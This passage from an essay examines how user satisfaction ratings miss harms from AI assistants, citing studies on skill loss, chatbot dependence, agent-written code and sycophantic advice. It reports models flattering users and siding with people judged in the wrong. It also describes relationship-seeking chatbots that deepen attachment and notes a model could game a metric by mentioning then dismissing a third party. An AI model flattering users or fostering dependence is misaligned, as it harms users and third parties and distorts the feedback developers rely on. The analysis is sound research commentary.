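A satisfaction rating would probably still have favoured the assistant. People who had it found the tasks easier, and all 26 finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Both groups said they had enjoyed the work, but the group without AI told Shen and Tamkin they had learned more. So users had some sense of the loss, and a more specific question could have revealed part of it.

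Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with assistants that do more of the work unprompted, because even composing a question made people think about the task.

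*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials in which AI help sometimes worsened and sometimes improved people's later performance without it. In the largest trial that randomized the kind of help, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Those with the ordinary version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice performance by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, access to an assistant raised people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week.

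The version with hints protected learning and also produced the better practice scores, so developers may not always have to choose between the two. But Fan points out that a company's records show what people produce with AI and hardly ever what they can do without it. The trials measure unaided ability only in particular settings, and the large datasets don't measure it at all, so nobody knows yet whether AI is reducing skills across the population.

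Lowering a cost the user feels now may contribute to worse outcomes later. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once help was removed. The help didn't necessarily cause this difference, because people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. Evidence from real practice is also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to elite contests.

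### Wanting more and liking it less

Emotional dependence is harder to detect from ratings, because a person who depends on a chatbot may rate it highly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who talked to it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

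This doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of topics, but people chose how long to talk, and someone going through a lonely month may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

The companion study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Problems are most likely in that group, but because it is small, they would hardly change an average over all users.

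Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and geared towards forming a bond. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of it for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

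| Outcome, on scales from 0 to 100 | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpfulness over the month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Meanwhile, attachment grew, and Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one additional person develops this pattern.

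The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health, so the trial shows attachment but neither benefit nor harm to health. Four weeks may be too short for either to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. But only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the people who didn't respond could still have been doing much better or much worse than those who did.

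Attachment can also raise retention, so a developer would have to measure liking, attachment and health separately and analyze heavy users as their own group.

### Costs that fall on the next change

Code that users keep can still make later work harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested this with pairs of changes to the same software. The first change came from either a person or an AI agent, and a model then attempted the second. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, building on the agent's code lowered the success rate more often than building on the person's, though the size of the effect varied by model and task.

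Standard measures of how maintainable code looks explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of trouble was that the agent's code behaved in subtly different ways, which a user would be unlikely to notice in a brief trial. The comparison covers only two changes in a row, and models made the second one, so the burden on human programmers could be larger or smaller.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked about 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 code repositories to see which quality problems they introduced and whether those problems persisted. It concludes that AI assistants carry hidden maintenance costs. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI sped up development temporarily, until accumulated code problems slowed it again. It also notes that most research stops soon after the code is written, so little is known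 about the long-term cost.

How easily code can be extended later is one of the simpler indirect outcomes to include in training. The developer can have a second model extend the code, run tests, and add the result to the first model's reward, without waiting for a user to need the change. This would cover only the kinds of change that somebody thought to try, but it would at least reward the assistant for writing code that others can build on.

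### People who never give a rating

The clock error harmed the salon's customers as much as it harmed the owner. The customers had no accounts with the assistant, so the developer's only sign of their complaints was one cancelled subscription.

When a model gives personal advice, the developer may never learn of the harm to others. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. In their two experiments with imagined disputes, a flattering reply made people 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship.

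The preprint suggests one reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Only the user rates the conversation, so the higher rating doesn't reflect the effect on a friend who never gets an apology.

Dividing by the share of harm that is visible can't correct for this. If no third party ever reports a problem, both the visible harm and the share are zero, and dividing zero by zero can't determine the total harm. The developer needs a separate source of evidence. It could ask a panel to judge a sample of replies from the other person's position, or count how often the assistant considers that person. The count would take less work but be easier to exploit, since a model can mention the friend and then dismiss them.

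### Whose judgment should count?

With better measurement, a developer can learn more about what happened to users, but must still decide which outcomes to value. For example, a programmer might let an assistant write all the code, give it five stars, and learn nothing about the library the code uses. Whether that session went well depends on whose judgment the developer accepts.

One view is that the programmer's own rating and choices should decide the weighting. Han and colleagues defend a similar view, arguing that expert raters follow guidelines researchers wrote, which may have little to do with what people want from a product. The programmer knows about the deadline and whether the library will ever come up again, and the developer knows neither. The most troubling objection is that an assistant can influence the choices that are supposed to justify its behavior. People who had spent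 a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot wanted more AI companionship than those who had spent it with a distant one, so their demand can't be independent evidence that the relationship-seeking chatbot was right for them.

On a second view, the right standard is what the programmer would endorse with full knowledge of the consequences. Sharma and colleagues lean this way. They distinguish passing preferences from the deeper principles that guide a person's life, and they treat later regret as a sign that a conversation went wrong. Hindsight ratings are a practical approximation of this standard. The view respects the user's values while allowing that the user may not know all the facts, but a developer has to guess what a fully informed user would say and may substitute its own opinions. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations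 could reflect a real desire to defer. Some people may understand exactly what they lose by letting an assistant write their messages and still prefer it.

A third view relies on other people's assessment of the user's welfare, for instance through a skill test or a standard loneliness questionnaire. This can detect harm that users never recognize, such as a false belief they still hold, but it risks paternalism. A programmer who needs a prototype by tonight could reasonably resent an assistant that insists on teaching. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces the user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. They also argue that losing a skill isn't always a harm; few people, for example, are worse off because satellite navigation has replaced steering by the stars.

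These views often agree, and then the developer doesn't need to choose between them. None of them justifies the salon's flawed plan, for example. When they conflict, the user's own choice seems the best default if the user can see the consequences and bears them personally. Outside judgments of welfare are easier to justify when the harm is severe, or when the assistant may have changed the user's judgment that it relies on. Harm to third parties is better handled with a minimum standard than with a weight, because even a well-informed user's approval can't excuse harm to someone else.

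Asking people in advance can resolve some of the conflict. Anthropic's account of the programming trial mentions learning modes in its own coding tool and in ChatGPT, which explain more and do less of the work. Someone who turns one on has accepted the slower pace, so the developer shouldn't treat a longer session as a failure. But the people who would gain most may never turn one on, and the logic-puzzle experiment suggests that many will take whatever help requires the least effort.

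### What the companies say they want

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it places significant weight on aligning its models' values with people's welfare, both in preparing releases and in long-term research. It calls user feedback critical to its decisions but says it is responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly. That puts the company somewhere between the first view and the third, because it counts users' ratings but reserves the right to overrule them.

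Anthropic writes that AI assistance should let people work more efficiently while developing new skills. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, call for assistants that support human autonomy and flourishing, and stress that each person has to discover their own values. This is closer to the second view, although a company that sets out to build users' skills is also judging what is good for them.

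Neither company says in its post how much approval it would give up for these aims. This matters because the participants who finished fastest in the programming trial were among those who learned least. An assistant trained mainly on speed and ratings would have moved people towards working that way, whatever its maker intended. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour is easier to check than a general commitment to welfare, because outsiders can ask which launches it has blocked and what users thought of those models.
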